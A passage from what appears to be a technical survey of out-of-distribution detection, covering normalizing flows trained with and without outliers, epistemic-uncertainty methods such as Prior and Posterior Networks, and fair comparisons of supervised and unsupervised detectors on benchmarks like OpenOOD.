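| Contrastive flow | Yes | 84.4% | 90.3% | 99.8% |

The contrastive flow improved on the plain flow by 25 points on house numbers, while the margin loss and the ratio barely helped. But the distance to the nearest ID features did almost as well as the contrastive flow without using any outliers in training. Scaling the features to length one had a larger effect than the outliers, since the nearest-neighbour method reached only 29.5% on house numbers without it. All the methods in the table also benefited indirectly from the outlier set, because MoCo learned their features from ImageNet.

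The differences were smaller when one CIFAR-10 class was ID and the other nine were outliers. The average AUROC was 95.2% for the plain flow, 95.6% for nearest neighbours, 95.4% for the ratio and 96.5% for the contrastive flow. Similar animals were the hardest to tell apart. A contrastive flow trained on deer had an AUROC of only 70.5% on horses.

Adding horses to the training outliers raised that figure to about 95%. With horses as the only training outliers, however, the flow's AUROC on the remaining eight classes was 93%, compared with 96.7% with ImageNet outliers, and lower than that of a flow trained without outliers. Such narrow training outliers harmed the ratio much more. Its AUROC fell from 96.5% to 75.6%, and it gave some images from those classes better scores than any deer.

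For data other than images, a developer may have no broad outlier set. For credit card fraud, Schmier and colleagues made artificial outliers by shuffling each feature separately, which removes the relations between features. The contrastive flow and the plain flow both reached an AUROC of 97.5%, so the artificial outliers did not help. The AUROC of the ratio fell to 41%.

Schmier and colleagues also trained a contrastive flow directly on pixels. It still beat the plain flow and the ratio, but training was less stable than on features, and it was worse at detecting unfamiliar outliers. A pixel flow took 162 milliseconds to process one image, while MoCo and a flow on its features together took 11.4.

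### Flows on features without outliers

Much of the improvement over pixel flows comes from the features, so a fair test of outlier training has to start from good feature flows. Kirichenko and colleagues trained RealNVP on CIFAR-10 features from an ImageNet classifier instead of on pixels, and the AUROC on house numbers rose from 6% to 73%. The features had 1,792 dimensions and the images 3,072, so the reduction in dimensions cannot fully explain the improvement.

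In *Feature Density Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalizing Flows*, Cook, Lavoie and Waslander (2024) reached 96.1% on house numbers. They used features from a CIFAR-10 classifier, scaled them to length one and trained the flow for a single pass through the data. Long feature vectors tend to indicate a confident classification, so without scaling, the flow could assign a low density to an unusually clear photograph of a cat.

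Training for longer made detection worse. After about a thousand passes, the AUROC on house numbers had fallen from 96.1% to 84.4%, because the flow's density had risen for outliers as well as for ID data. The decline began long before the usual signs of overfitting, and the best stopping point depended on the outliers, so a developer would need validation outliers to find it. Cook and colleagues used one pass throughout, but they used test outliers to observe that short training helped, so the choice was not entirely independent of outlier data.

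Their results on ImageNet-1K varied with the features and the outliers. With features from a ResNet-50, the flow reached 98.2% on photographs of textures, compared with 90.4% for ReAct, a simple method that limits unusually large features before computing the energy score. On iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs, the flow reached 81.8%, compared with 96.4% for ReAct. With features from another network, Swin-T, the flow was slightly ahead on iNaturalist, at 92.2% against 90.0%.

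Changing the loss can reduce the decline in detection that comes with long training. *Quantile-Based Maximum Likelihood Training for Outlier Detection* (Taghikhah, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) replaces the average log density of each batch with its 5% quantile. In a batch of 128 images, this is roughly the seventh-lowest value, so training concentrates on unusual ID inputs. On one set of outliers, detection kept improving with this loss, whereas with the average it peaked after a few passes and then declined.

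For CIFAR-10, their method accepted 17.2% of outliers at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs, compared with 33.0% for the energy score. In experiments by Liu and colleagues with the same network design and test sets, Outlier Exposure accepted 8.5%. A well-trained feature flow thus closed much of the gap between the energy score and Outlier Exposure without using outliers, but training with real outliers still worked clearly better. For CIFAR-100, the flow accepted 67.9%, only slightly better than the energy score at 73.6%, and the Mahalanobis score did better than the flow.

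### Defects with a few known examples

Factories often have many images of good products and a few images of defects. *Same Same But DifferNet*, a 2020 paper on defect detection, trains a flow only on images of good products. It extracts features at several image sizes so that both small scratches and larger faults can affect the density. It also combines the results from several transformed versions of each image. Tracing the score back to the pixels shows where the defect is.

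Yao, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Explicit Boundary Guided Semi-Push-Pull Contrastive Learning for Supervised Anomaly Detection*, also use the known defects. They try to avoid the bias that a small set of labelled anomalies can cause. They train in two stages:

1. Fit a flow to features of normal products only, and place a boundary at a low percentile of their log densities, such as the first. About 1% of normal features fall below it.
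2. Continue training with the defects. The added loss raises normal features that lie below the boundary, and lowers defects until they are a fixed margin below it.

Suppose the boundary is at −0.30 on the rescaled log density and the margin is 0.10. A normal feature at −0.32 contributes 0.02 to the loss, and a defect at −0.35 contributes 0.05. A defect at −0.60 contributes nothing because it is more than 0.10 below the boundary.

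The loss is bounded for the same reason that the contrastive flow has a floor, but the known defects influence the result less. They do not affect where the boundary lies, and the second stage keeps the ordinary likelihood loss on all normal features. In the bin example, this likelihood loss would discourage the model from giving up 40% of the ID inputs. Yao and colleagues also create more training defects by cutting out known ones, altering them and pasting them onto normal products.

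They report an AUROC of 99.3% for whole images on MVTec AD, a standard collection of industrial photographs. This figure does not separately measure how well the method detects new types of defect, which matters most for a factory that has seen only a few types.

### What a flow adds to a discriminator

If the test outliers come from the same distribution as the training outliers, a flow has no theoretical advantage over a binary discriminator, which can learn the optimal ranking directly. Any advantage would have to be on other kinds of outliers, especially those far from all the training data.

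The earlier one-dimensional example, with ID inputs centred on 0 and training outliers on 4, shows the possible benefit. The table gives the share of outliers each score misses when it accepts 95% of ID inputs, assuming every density is exact.

| Score | Outliers with mean 4 (as in training) | Outliers with mean −4 |
|---|---|---|
| Density ratio or optimal discriminator | 0.9% | Nearly 100% |
| ID density | 2.1% | 2.1% |
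| Positive difference | 1.5% | 3.3% |

The discriminator accepts everything below 1.645, however far away it is. The positive difference accepts only inputs between about −2.16 and 1.82, since its density falls towards zero on both sides. It detects the training outliers better than the ID density does, and is only slightly worse at detecting outliers on the opposite side. Where both densities are tiny, their ratio can still be enormous because training outliers are even rarer than ID inputs, but their difference must be tiny.

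This advantage depends on a good density estimate. A normal curve is easy to fit in one dimension, but the pixel flows assigned a higher density to images of house numbers than to their training images. Using features instead of pixels makes the estimate more useful, but features also help simpler detectors, as the nearest-neighbour results show.

Schmier and colleagues did not compare their flow with a binary discriminator trained on the same MoCo features and ImageNet outliers, so it is unclear how much of the flow's performance comes from modelling a density and how much from the features and outliers. The results for the ratio of two flows do not resolve this, because a discriminator estimates the ratio directly and may make different errors where data is sparse.

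A developer who already has good features should therefore try a discriminator and a nearest-neighbour score first, since both are simpler to train than a flow. A flow is worth the extra work if tests on several kinds of validation outliers show that it rejects inputs far from the ID data that the discriminator accepts. A flow may also be useful when a system needs the density itself, as posterior networks do to estimate epistemic uncertainty.

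## Measuring epistemic uncertainty with supervised density models

A density over features can help explain why a prediction is unreliable, which a rejection score alone does not. Charpentier, Zügner and Günnemann (2020), in *Posterior Network*, give the example of a handwritten digit that could be either a 0 or a 6. A digit classifier has seen many similar shapes, and more training data would not settle which digit the writer meant. This uncertainty is aleatoric, meaning it comes from noise or ambiguity in the data. If the classifier is given a photograph of a dog, the uncertainty is epistemic, meaning it comes from a lack of knowledge. The training data did not determine what the network should output for dogs, but more examples could.

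Class probabilities cannot reliably separate the ambiguous digit from the photograph. The network might give both images a probability of 0.5 for "0" and 0.5 for "6", and a detector based on the maximum softmax probability would then reject both. With a separate measure of epistemic uncertainty, a system could reject the photograph and send the digit, along with its two likely readings, to a person.

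A measure of epistemic uncertainty is hard to check. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, point out that aleatoric uncertainty has a correct value because every input has a true distribution of classes, but epistemic uncertainty does not, because it also depends on the learner's assumptions. Papers therefore often test such a measure indirectly, by how well it detects OOD inputs.

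### Low feature density as a sign of missing knowledge

In *Uncertainty quantification and out-of-distribution detection using surjective normalizing flows*, Dirmeier, Hong and colleagues (2023) describe epistemic uncertainty as inversely proportional to the density of the training data. A network's predictions should be well determined for inputs that resemble many training examples, but they depend more on the architecture and on chance for inputs that resemble few.

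Deep Deterministic Uncertainty (DDU), which Jishnu Mukhoti and others published in 2023, applies this idea to an ordinary classifier. It fits a Gaussian to the features of each class and adds the densities, weighted by class size. A low total indicates epistemic uncertainty. If the total is high, the entropy of the class probabilities measures aleatoric uncertainty. The ambiguous digit should have high density and high entropy. DDU resembles the Mahalanobis score, but each class has its own covariance and all classes contribute to the result.

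The method assumes that unfamiliar inputs have unfamiliar features. This assumption fails if the network maps a new kind of input onto the features of a known class, a problem called feature collapse. The dogs that the Mahalanobis score failed to detect are an earlier example.

To prevent collapse, DDU constrains the feature extractor $h$ so that, for any two inputs $x$ and $x'$,

$$K_l\, d(x,x') \;\le\; d(h(x),h(x')) \;\le\; K_u\, d(x,x').$$

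The lower bound stops different inputs from getting the same features, and the upper bound stops small changes from having large effects. DDU encourages both with residual layers, which output $x + g(x)$, and with spectral normalisation, which limits how far $g$ can stretch differences. If $g$ stretches any difference by a factor of at most 0.5, the layer changes distances by a factor between 0.5 and 1.5. But over ten such layers, a distance could still shrink to about a thousandth of its original size. The constraint also preserves pixel distances between images, which may be only weakly related to whether two photographs show the same kind of object.

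Density has two further limits as a measure of knowledge. It depends on how the features are encoded, as Le Lan and Dinh showed for inputs in general. It also integrates to one however much data there is, so a density of 0.05 can come from a hundred examples or a million. Density can therefore show that a network has seen fewer examples in one region than in another, but not whether it has seen enough.

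Dirmeier and colleagues replaced the Gaussians with a surjective flow, which drops some dimensions between its layers. They applied it to a network that predicts a person's next location from simulated movement histories. The outliers came from simulated people with different habits. The test compared the mean log densities of groups of histories, so it did not classify single histories. For people with a fixed 50% chance of exploring somewhere new, groups of 100 gave an average p-value of about $10^{-24}$ with the surjective flow, $4 \times 10^{-11}$ with an ordinary flow and 0.47 with a Gaussian mixture.

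Both flows detected the change easily, so the main difference was between the flows and the mixture. The flows were also too sensitive. With groups of 200, histories from unchanged people had average p-values of about 0.01, so the usual 5% threshold would tend to flag ordinary test data.

### Prior Networks

A network can also predict its epistemic uncertainty directly, by outputting a distribution over class probabilities instead of a single set. The usual choice is the Dirichlet distribution, which has one positive parameter $\alpha_k$ for each of the $K$ classes. Its density at the class probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_K$ is proportional to $\prod_k p_k^{\alpha_k - 1}$. The mean probability of class $k$ is $\alpha_k/\alpha_0$, where $\alpha_0$ is the sum of the parameters. If every parameter is 1, all possible class probabilities are equally plausible. A larger sum concentrates the distribution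 around its mean.

Andrey Malinin and Mark Gales introduced Prior Networks in 2018, which learn these parameters from ID data and training outliers. For an ID example, the target is a large parameter for the correct class and 1 for the others. For an outlier, every target parameter is 1, which gives a flat distribution. Their 2019 version minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\mathrm{Dir}(\alpha(x))\,\|\,\mathrm{Dir}(\mathbf{1}+\nu e_y))\big] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{out}}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\mathrm{Dir}(\alpha(x))\,\|\,\mathrm{Dir}(\mathbf{1}))\big].$$

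KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the difference between two distributions. The vector $\mathbf{1}$ has a 1 for every class, $e_y$ has a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere, $\nu$ is a large number and $\gamma$ weights the outliers. With ten classes and $\nu = 100$, the target sum is 110 for ID inputs and 10 for outliers. A low sum $\alpha_0$ indicates that an input is unfamiliar.

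Outlier Exposure can represent uncertainty only by making the class probabilities uniform, while a Prior Network can represent it in two ways. For an ID input that belongs equally often to two classes, a Prior Network can give those classes large, equal Dirichlet parameters. For an outlier, it gives every class a small parameter.

Charpentier and colleagues object that no set of outliers can represent everything outside the ID distribution. A Prior Network's predicted parameters can take any value far from the training data, so its predictions there may be extremely confident. Binary discriminators have the same problem.

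### Posterior Networks

A Posterior Network takes its Dirichlet parameters from densities and needs no outliers. It starts from the standard way to estimate class probabilities from counts. Before seeing any data, each class has a prior count of 1. Each observation of a class adds 1 to its count, and the results are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution. A classifier rarely sees the same input twice, so the method replaces real counts with pseudo-counts:

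$$\alpha_c(x) = 1 + N_c\, p(z(x)\,|\,c).$$

Here $N_c$ is the number of training examples in class $c$, and $z(x)$ is a short feature vector that an encoder network computes from the input $x$. A separate normalising flow for each class gives the density $p(z\,|\,c)$. Each density integrates to one, so the pseudo-counts of a class integrate to $N_c$ over the feature space and cannot be high everywhere.

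Suppose there are two classes with 1,000 examples each.

| Input | Densities | Dirichlet parameters | Mean probability of class 1 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and familiar | 0.05, 0.0001 | 51, 1.1 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Ambiguous but familiar | 0.05, 0.05 | 51, 51 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Unfamiliar | almost 0, almost 0 | about 1, 1 | 0.50 | 0.29 |

The last two inputs have the same mean class probabilities, but their sums are 102 and 2. The ambiguous digit belongs in the second row and the photograph of a dog in the third.

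Density depends on the scale of the features, so these counts are not literal numbers of similar examples. Doubling every coordinate of a ten-dimensional feature space divides each density by 1,024. A pseudo-count of 50 then becomes about 0.05, although the features contain the same information.

Charpentier and colleagues train the encoder and flows together. Their loss is the cross-entropy averaged over the predicted Dirichlet distribution, minus a small multiple of that distribution's entropy. The first term rewards confident, correct predictions, while the second discourages needless confidence. The standard version's flows have only 80 parameters per class.

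An ablation on Sensorless Drive, a dataset of 49 measurements per example, shows how much the densities contribute. Two of the dataset's 11 classes served as outliers. The full method reached an AUPR of 88.7%, with ID inputs as the positive class and $\alpha_0$ as the score. Removing the flows lowered AUPR to 31.2%, and replacing the new loss with ordinary cross-entropy lowered it to 82.6%. Training the flows on a fixed, already trained encoder gave 71.8%, so joint training also helped.

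The same measure gives the following results for a classifier of handwritten digits.

| Network | Training outliers | Japanese characters (KMNIST) | Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior Network | Uniform noise | 53.8% | 72.2% |
| Prior Network | Clothing | 78.1% | 100.0% |
| Posterior Network | None | 94.6% | 97.2% |

The Prior Network trained with clothing images as outliers detected clothing perfectly but remained well behind the Posterior Network on characters. Charpentier and colleagues also tested the networks on images with pixel values up to 255, after training them on values between 0 and 1. The Posterior Network scored 100% on these images, while the Prior Network trained with clothing scored 87.5% on clothing and only 9.1% on characters. These comparisons show that noise and a single narrow outlier set are weak training outliers. They do not include a Prior Network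 trained with a broad collection of outliers, which worked much better than narrow sets for other objectives.

For CIFAR-10 with house numbers as outliers, the results do not clearly favour the epistemic score. With a VGG16 encoder, a standard image network, the sum $\alpha_0$ scored 77.7%, compared with 80.2% for the largest mean class probability. The mean probability also did better with the three other encoders tested, scoring 79.9% against 72.3% with a ResNet. Charpentier and colleagues treat the mean probability as an aleatoric score, but it combines both kinds of uncertainty, since small pseudo-counts pull the mean towards a uniform distribution. Rejecting inputs by this score would also reject the ambiguous digit.

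*Natural Posterior Network* (Charpentier, Borchert et al., 2021) uses a single flow for all classes. The flow's density, multiplied by a constant, gives the total evidence for an input, while a linear layer predicts the class probabilities. The final prediction averages the prior and the linear layer's prediction, weighted by the prior count and the evidence respectively. Suppose the linear layer predicts 0.9 and 0.1 for two classes, and the total prior count is 2, split evenly between them. With evidence of 100, the mean probability of the first class is $(1 + 90)/102$, or 0.89. With evidence of 0.1, it is 0.52.

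The design also works for regression and predicting counts, because the same weighted average applies to other families of distributions. Charpentier and colleagues made the multiplying constant grow with the number of feature dimensions and found that this helped the density cover larger volumes. This adjustment is another sign that the evidence is not a literal count.

### Class labels and outliers in flow training

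A flow can learn class structure without predicting a Dirichlet distribution. *FlowCon* (Aathreya and Canavan, 2024) trains one flow on the features of a fixed classifier with a contrastive loss. This loss uses the class labels to pull together the latent distributions of images from the same class and push apart those of different classes. An earlier method cited in the paper needs a flow for every class and layer, or 400 flows for CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-18.

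After training, FlowCon averages the learned means and standard deviations within each class, which gives one Gaussian per class. An input's score is its highest density under any of these Gaussians, so an ambiguous input in a familiar region can still pass as in-distribution. FlowCon trains without outliers, so its supervision comes from class labels. Aathreya and Canavan train it for 700 passes through the data, but Cook and colleagues found that long training made their feature flow worse at detection. FlowCon's contrastive loss may change this, but a developer should use validation outliers to check.

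*Distributional Uncertainty for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Kim, Jo and colleagues, 2025) uses outliers in training for street-scene segmentation, where a network assigns a class to every pixel. The method adds parts to a fixed segmentation network and trains them on street photographs with objects pasted in from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. An energy-based flow produces two values for each pixel, one for ID and one for OOD. These become the parameters of a Beta distribution, which is a Dirichlet distribution for two classes.

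Training encourages high variance at outlier pixels, and the detection score is the entropy of the Beta distribution, which is high when the evidence is weak or balanced. Parameters of 1 for ID and 51 for OOD would mean strong evidence for an outlier, yet they give the same entropy as 51 for ID and 1 for OOD. The method therefore depends on training to keep the evidence weak at outlier pixels.

Kim and colleagues added their score to RPL, an existing detector that also trains on outliers. The table gives FPR95, where lower is better, and AUPR, where higher is better.

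| Test set | FPR95, RPL | FPR95, with Beta score | AUPR, RPL | AUPR, with Beta score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fishyscapes Static | 0.85% | 1.03% | 92.5% | 93.8% |
| Fishyscapes Lost and Found | 4.76% | 3.53% | 70.6% | 71.3% |
| SMIYC Anomaly | 7.18% | 6.87% | 88.6% | 89.5% |
| SMIYC Obstacle | 0.09% | 0.11% | 96.9% | 96.3% |

The changes are small and go in both directions. On a fifth set, RoadAnomaly, AUPR rose from 71.6% to 75.5%, while FPR95 worsened from 17.7% to 18.5%. Without RPL, the Beta score had an FPR95 of 72.0% on this set, only slightly better than the 74.1% of a plain energy score. Most of the detector's performance thus comes from RPL, and the uncertainty model adds little.

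### Does the score measure epistemic uncertainty?

A score that detects out-of-distribution inputs well may not measure missing knowledge. *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (Shen, Ryu et al., 2024) examines this problem in evidential deep learning, the family of methods in which one network predicts a distribution over class probabilities. This family includes Prior and Posterior Networks.

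For the divergence used in the Prior Network loss above, the best Dirichlet parameters at an input are the average of the targets it receives. If the input is ID with probability $p(i|x)$ (counting each outlier $\gamma$ times), the average is

$$\alpha_k(x) = 1 + \nu\,p(i|x)\,p(k|x,i), \qquad \alpha_0(x) = K + \nu\,p(i|x).$$

The sum $\alpha_0$ therefore ranks inputs exactly as an optimal binary discriminator would. It measures how much an input resembles the ID data compared with the chosen outliers. If a developer collects a hundred times as many ID and outlier examples, the classifier may improve greatly, but the optimal $\alpha_0$ stays the same.

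A flow trained to assign low density to outliers has a similar problem. In the earlier three-bin example, the optimal density was zero in bins that held 40% of the ID inputs. If low density meant high epistemic uncertainty, that uncertainty would be highest for inputs that made up a large part of the training data.

Bengs and colleagues question whether minimising a loss can train a network to represent its epistemic uncertainty faithfully. Their simplest example is a coin. Suppose seven of ten tosses are heads. A learner should estimate the probability of heads at about 0.7, with considerable uncertainty because there were so few tosses. But if the loss is the cross-entropy averaged over the predicted distribution, any spread in that distribution increases the loss. Predicting exactly 0.7 gives a loss of 0.61 per toss, while dividing belief equally between 0.5 and 0.9 gives 0.73. The loss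 is therefore lowest when the learner is completely certain of 0.7, even though it has seen only ten tosses.

Evidential methods avoid this by penalizing distributions that are far from flat, with a weight $\lambda$. This weight then largely determines the reported uncertainty. Bengs and colleagues simulated 1,000 tosses of a fair coin and measured the entropy of the best prediction on a scale where 0 means complete certainty and about 10 means a flat distribution. The entropy was 0 for $\lambda = 0.00001$, 4.9 for $\lambda = 0.1$, 6.4 for $\lambda = 1$ and 8.2 for $\lambda = 10$.

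For $\lambda = 1$, the entropy fell from 9.6 at ten tosses to 3.2 at 100,000. Applying a single penalty to the whole sample would produce about the same values. Bengs and colleagues point out that network training instead applies the penalty to every example, so its influence does not fade as the dataset grows. They suggest that $\lambda$ could decrease with sample size, but the developer's choice of $\lambda$ would still set the uncertainty.

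Shen and colleagues derive the exact optimum for this kind of training. For Posterior Networks and several related methods, the target at an ID input is a Dirichlet distribution with parameters $1 + p(k|x)/\lambda$. If the true class probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, then with $\lambda = 0.01$ the target parameters are 91 and 11, and the standard deviation of the first probability is 0.03. With $\lambda = 0.001$, the parameters are 901 and 101, and the standard deviation is about 0.01. The formula does not depend on the number of training examples, so the uncertainty remains even with unlimited data.

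Experiments supported this. When Shen and colleagues enlarged the training set, accuracy on held-out images rose while the average epistemic uncertainty stayed almost constant. The aleatoric uncertainty changed with $\lambda$, although it should depend only on the data. A developer can repeat the first test by training on a tenth of the data and then on all of it. If uncertainty on held-out ID inputs hardly changes, the score is not measuring a lack of data.

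**Why the methods can still detect outliers.** Shen and colleagues compare evidential training to the energy training of Liu and colleagues. If the energy is $-\log \alpha_0$, both train a network to give low energy to ID inputs and, if training includes outliers, high energy to those. On CIFAR-10, smaller values of $\lambda$, which raise the target for ID inputs, consistently improved detection. Methods that use training outliers or flow densities had no clear advantage over a simpler evidential method without them. Shen and colleagues attribute this partly to Prior Networks' sensitivity to the architecture and to the difficulty of estimating densities even in a moderate number of dimensions.

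*Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (2024) makes the related criticism that the learned uncertainty does not match a suitable reference distribution, such as the spread of predictions from models trained on different samples of the data.

According to Shen and colleagues, some of Bengs and colleagues' proofs against evidential methods are faulty because they treat the differential entropy of a distribution concentrated on a single point as 0, when it is minus infinity. Correcting this error does not vindicate evidential methods, since Shen and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a different argument.

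A better defence uses the pseudo-count formula. If the encoder and flows stay fixed, the counts grow in proportion to the number of examples, and uncertainty falls as it should. Charpentier and colleagues assume a fixed encoder and flows when they describe how the method behaves with more data. The objection applies to joint training, where the encoder can pack features more tightly or spread them out until the counts approach the target. Because DDU fits its densities after training the classifier, the theorem does not cover it, but its densities do not reflect the amount of data either.

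The theorem also describes ID inputs at the minimum of the loss. It does not refute the claim that a normalised density must become small far from the training features. That property may be enough for someone who only wants to reject outliers, and Shen and colleagues accept that evidential methods can be efficient detectors. They object to reading the scores as separate measurements of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty.

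Their remedy is to train several classifiers on random subsets of the data, then train one network to predict a Dirichlet distribution that matches the spread of their predictions. This spread has a clearer meaning, because it shows how much the prediction would change with different training data. The method was among the best in their tests, with the clearest gains on CIFAR-100, and its uncertainty fell as the dataset grew. Training the extra classifiers takes more computation. The method also assumes that the classifiers will disagree about outliers, but they may not if they all rely on the same feature.

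### Uncertainty in the density itself

A flow's density is an estimate, so a low value may reflect a poor fit rather than an unfamiliar input. One way to check is to train several flows and measure how much they disagree. Two 2026 particle physics studies tested whether the uncertainty estimates from such checks cover the real error, but neither tested OOD detection.

In *An end-to-end framework for uncertainty-aware validation of generative models*, Badaracco, Benevedes and colleagues (2026) trained 512 flows on resampled versions of 100,000 training examples. They combined up to 128 of these in a weighted average and treated the uncertainty in the weights as the uncertainty in the density estimate. They tested whether fresh data were compatible with the estimate, given that uncertainty. If the stated uncertainty covers the error, the test's median p-value should be about 0.5.

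With two-dimensional artificial data, the ensemble of 128 flows did well, with a median p-value of about 0.43 even with 200,000 test examples. Without the uncertainty in the weights, the same ensemble clearly failed at 100,000. An ensemble of 32 flows was too small to help much. At 50,000 examples, its p-value was 0.09 with the uncertainty and 0.07 without it.

The result was different for particle jets, which are sprays of particles. A neural network had summarised each jet in four numbers. Every ensemble had failed by the time the number of test examples reached about 20,000, whether or not the uncertainty was included. The stated uncertainty was negligible compared with the actual error.

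This happens because the ensemble can only change the weights of its fixed members. If every flow gives a peak 90% of its true density, so does any weighted average of them. The estimated uncertainty is small because the flows agree, even though they are all wrong. Badaracco and colleagues got better coverage from a Gaussian mixture whose parameters could all vary, but on the jets even that was reliable only up to about 20,000 test examples.

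In *Know What You Don't Flow*, Butter, Diefenbacher and colleagues (2026) tested a Bayesian flow, which learns a distribution over its network weights instead of a single value for each. On two-dimensional artificial data, its uncertainty fell in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of training examples as that number grew from 125 to 512,000. Uncertainty from limited data should behave this way, but Shen and colleagues found that the uncertainty from evidential methods does not.

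However, the Bayesian flow's uncertainty estimates did not reflect noise that Butter and colleagues added to the density values used in training. A second model, which learned the size of the density error along with the density, tracked the noise closely, but its error estimates did not change with the number of training examples. This model needs the true density as a training target. When the true density is unknown, Butter and colleagues start from a rough density and correct it with the density ratio from a classifier.

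For OOD detection, the greater danger is an error that all the flows share. Pixel flows, for example, give high density to images of house numbers. The members of an ensemble of pixel flows would probably all do so, and their agreement would make the mistake look well supported. Combining flows with different architectures or features might reveal some shared errors, but only tests on real outliers can show whether the resulting score detects them.

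## Comparing supervised with unsupervised detectors

In most published comparisons, detectors trained with outliers (supervised) do better than those trained without them (unsupervised). But many of these comparisons use test outliers that closely resemble the training outliers, and a real system may receive very different ones. When the test outliers are less like the training outliers, the advantage of supervised detectors shrinks, and some unsupervised detectors do better.

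### Setting up a fair test

The two detectors in a fair comparison should differ only in whether they train on outliers. They should have the same network design, ID data, pretraining and tuning effort. Pretraining is easy to overlook, but a network pretrained on hundreds of millions of web images has probably been trained on images of the categories that later serve as test outliers, even if the detector built on it is called unsupervised.

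Supervised and unsupervised detectors may need different scores. In *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, Wang, Vaze and Han (2024) applied ReAct, which limits unusually large features, to networks trained on CIFAR-10. ReAct lowered the average AUROC of the energy score from 94.5% to 93.5% with ordinary training, and from 98.6% to 84.5% with Outlier Exposure. Comparing the networks only with ReAct would have made outlier training look harmful.

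The training, validation and test outliers should be of different kinds, and each detector needs several training runs. On far-OOD inputs for CIFAR-100, Zhang and colleagues report an AUROC of 81.4% for Outlier Exposure and 82.4% for nearest neighbours. The Outlier Exposure result had a standard deviation of 1.5 points over three runs, so a single run could have put either method ahead.

A single average also hides how the result depends on the number of training outliers and their distance from the test outliers. Wang and colleagues measure this distance in the feature space of a pretrained network. For each test outlier, they find the $K$ nearest training outliers, then average over all of these distances:

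$$D = \frac{1}{K\,|T|}\sum_{x \in T}\sum_{k=1}^{K} d\big(z(x), z_k(x)\big).$$

Here $T$ is the set of test outliers, $z(x)$ is the feature vector of $x$ scaled to length one, and $z_k(x)$ is the feature vector of its $k$-th nearest training outlier. To see where outlier training stops being useful, one could plot AUROC against $D$, with a line for each number of training outliers and one for the unsupervised detector. None of the benchmarks below provides the complete plot, but several cover parts of it.

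### Testing on a third dataset

Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018), in *Does Your Model Know the Digit 6 Is Not a Cat?*, proposed a protocol called OD-test, which uses three datasets:

1. Choose a source dataset as the ID data, and train any model that the method needs on it.
2. Use a second dataset as outliers to train the detector or set its threshold.
3. Measure accuracy on new source images and a third dataset, which the detector has never seen.

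They repeated this with seven image datasets and two kinds of noise, which gave 308 combinations per method. Each test had equal numbers of ID inputs and outliers, so guessing would be 50% accurate.

A binary classifier separated its two training datasets almost perfectly, but its average accuracy on the third dataset was only 68%. A test with only two datasets would have missed this drop. Unsupervised scores also did poorly. Even the best method, ODIN, had an average accuracy below 80%. ODIN slightly alters each input and softens the class probabilities before taking the largest one. The distance to the nearest training image, computed from raw pixels, did better on average than the maximum softmax probability.

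These accuracies cannot be compared directly with AUROCs, because they also depend on the threshold. A detector may rank a third dataset correctly and still misclassify its examples if they score lower than the outliers used to set the threshold. This affects unsupervised scores too, because their thresholds also came from the second dataset.

The second dataset was also always a single collection, such as CIFAR-100 or handwritten digits. OD-test therefore shows that a detector trained on a narrow set of outliers may fail on other kinds, as the discriminators trained only on house numbers did, but it does not test detectors trained on a broad set.

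### Separate outlier sets in OpenOOD

OpenOOD v1.5, the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, uses broad training outliers whose categories do not appear in the test sets. For CIFAR, they started with the 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1K and removed the 200 in Tiny ImageNet, which serves as a test set. They then used WordNet, a database of word meanings, to remove another 203 classes related to CIFAR's. The remaining 597 classes form the training outlier set, Tiny ImageNet-597. For ImageNet-200, the training outliers are ImageNet-800.

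The validation outliers for CIFAR are 1,000 Tiny ImageNet images from 20 categories that do not appear in the test set. Zhang and colleagues left supervised detectors out of the ImageNet-1K benchmark because it was too hard to find training outliers that did not overlap with the test outliers.

The table shows AUROC for a ResNet-18, averaged over three runs. ASH removes a large share of the activations in a late layer before computing the energy score.

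| Detector | Training outliers | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet-200, near | ImageNet-200, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | No | 88.0% | 90.7% | 83.3% | 90.1% |
| Nearest neighbours | No | 90.6% | 93.0% | 81.6% | 93.2% |
| ASH | No | 75.3% | 78.5% | 82.4% | 93.9% |
| CIDER | No | 90.7% | 94.7% | 80.6% | 90.7% |
| Outlier Exposure | Yes | 94.8% | 96.0% | 84.8% | 89.0% |

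Outlier Exposure has the highest near-OOD result on both datasets, but its lead on ImageNet-200 is small. It does worse on far-OOD inputs for ImageNet-200 than the maximum softmax probability of an ordinary network, and almost five points worse than ASH. The unsupervised method LogitNorm, which keeps the logit vector at a constant length during training, reaches 96.7% on far-OOD inputs for CIFAR-10, slightly more than Outlier Exposure.

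Results on CIFAR-100 were similar. Outlier Exposure raised near-OOD AUROC from 80.3% to 88.3%, but its far-OOD AUROC was 81.4%, below the 85.7% of G-ODIN, which changes the classifier's output layer and needs no outliers.

Training on outliers may help more with near-OOD inputs because of where the images come from. For CIFAR, the training outliers share a source with Tiny ImageNet. ImageNet-200 has a similar overlap, because its near-OOD test set, SSB-hard, consists of 49,000 images from the larger ImageNet-21K. The far-OOD sets contain textures and photographs from other collections. Using different categories for the training and test outliers prevents the most obvious leak, but a network can still benefit from having trained on images from the same source.

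Comparing Outlier Exposure with the best of about thirty unsupervised detectors on each test unfairly favors the unsupervised side, because a developer has to choose one detector in advance. Zhang and colleagues found no method that won on every dataset. ASH, for example, is among the best detectors in the table on far-OOD inputs for ImageNet-200 but by far the worst on CIFAR-10. It would be fairer to choose the unsupervised detector with the same validation outliers used to tune the supervised one, or with the conformal tests described in the next section.

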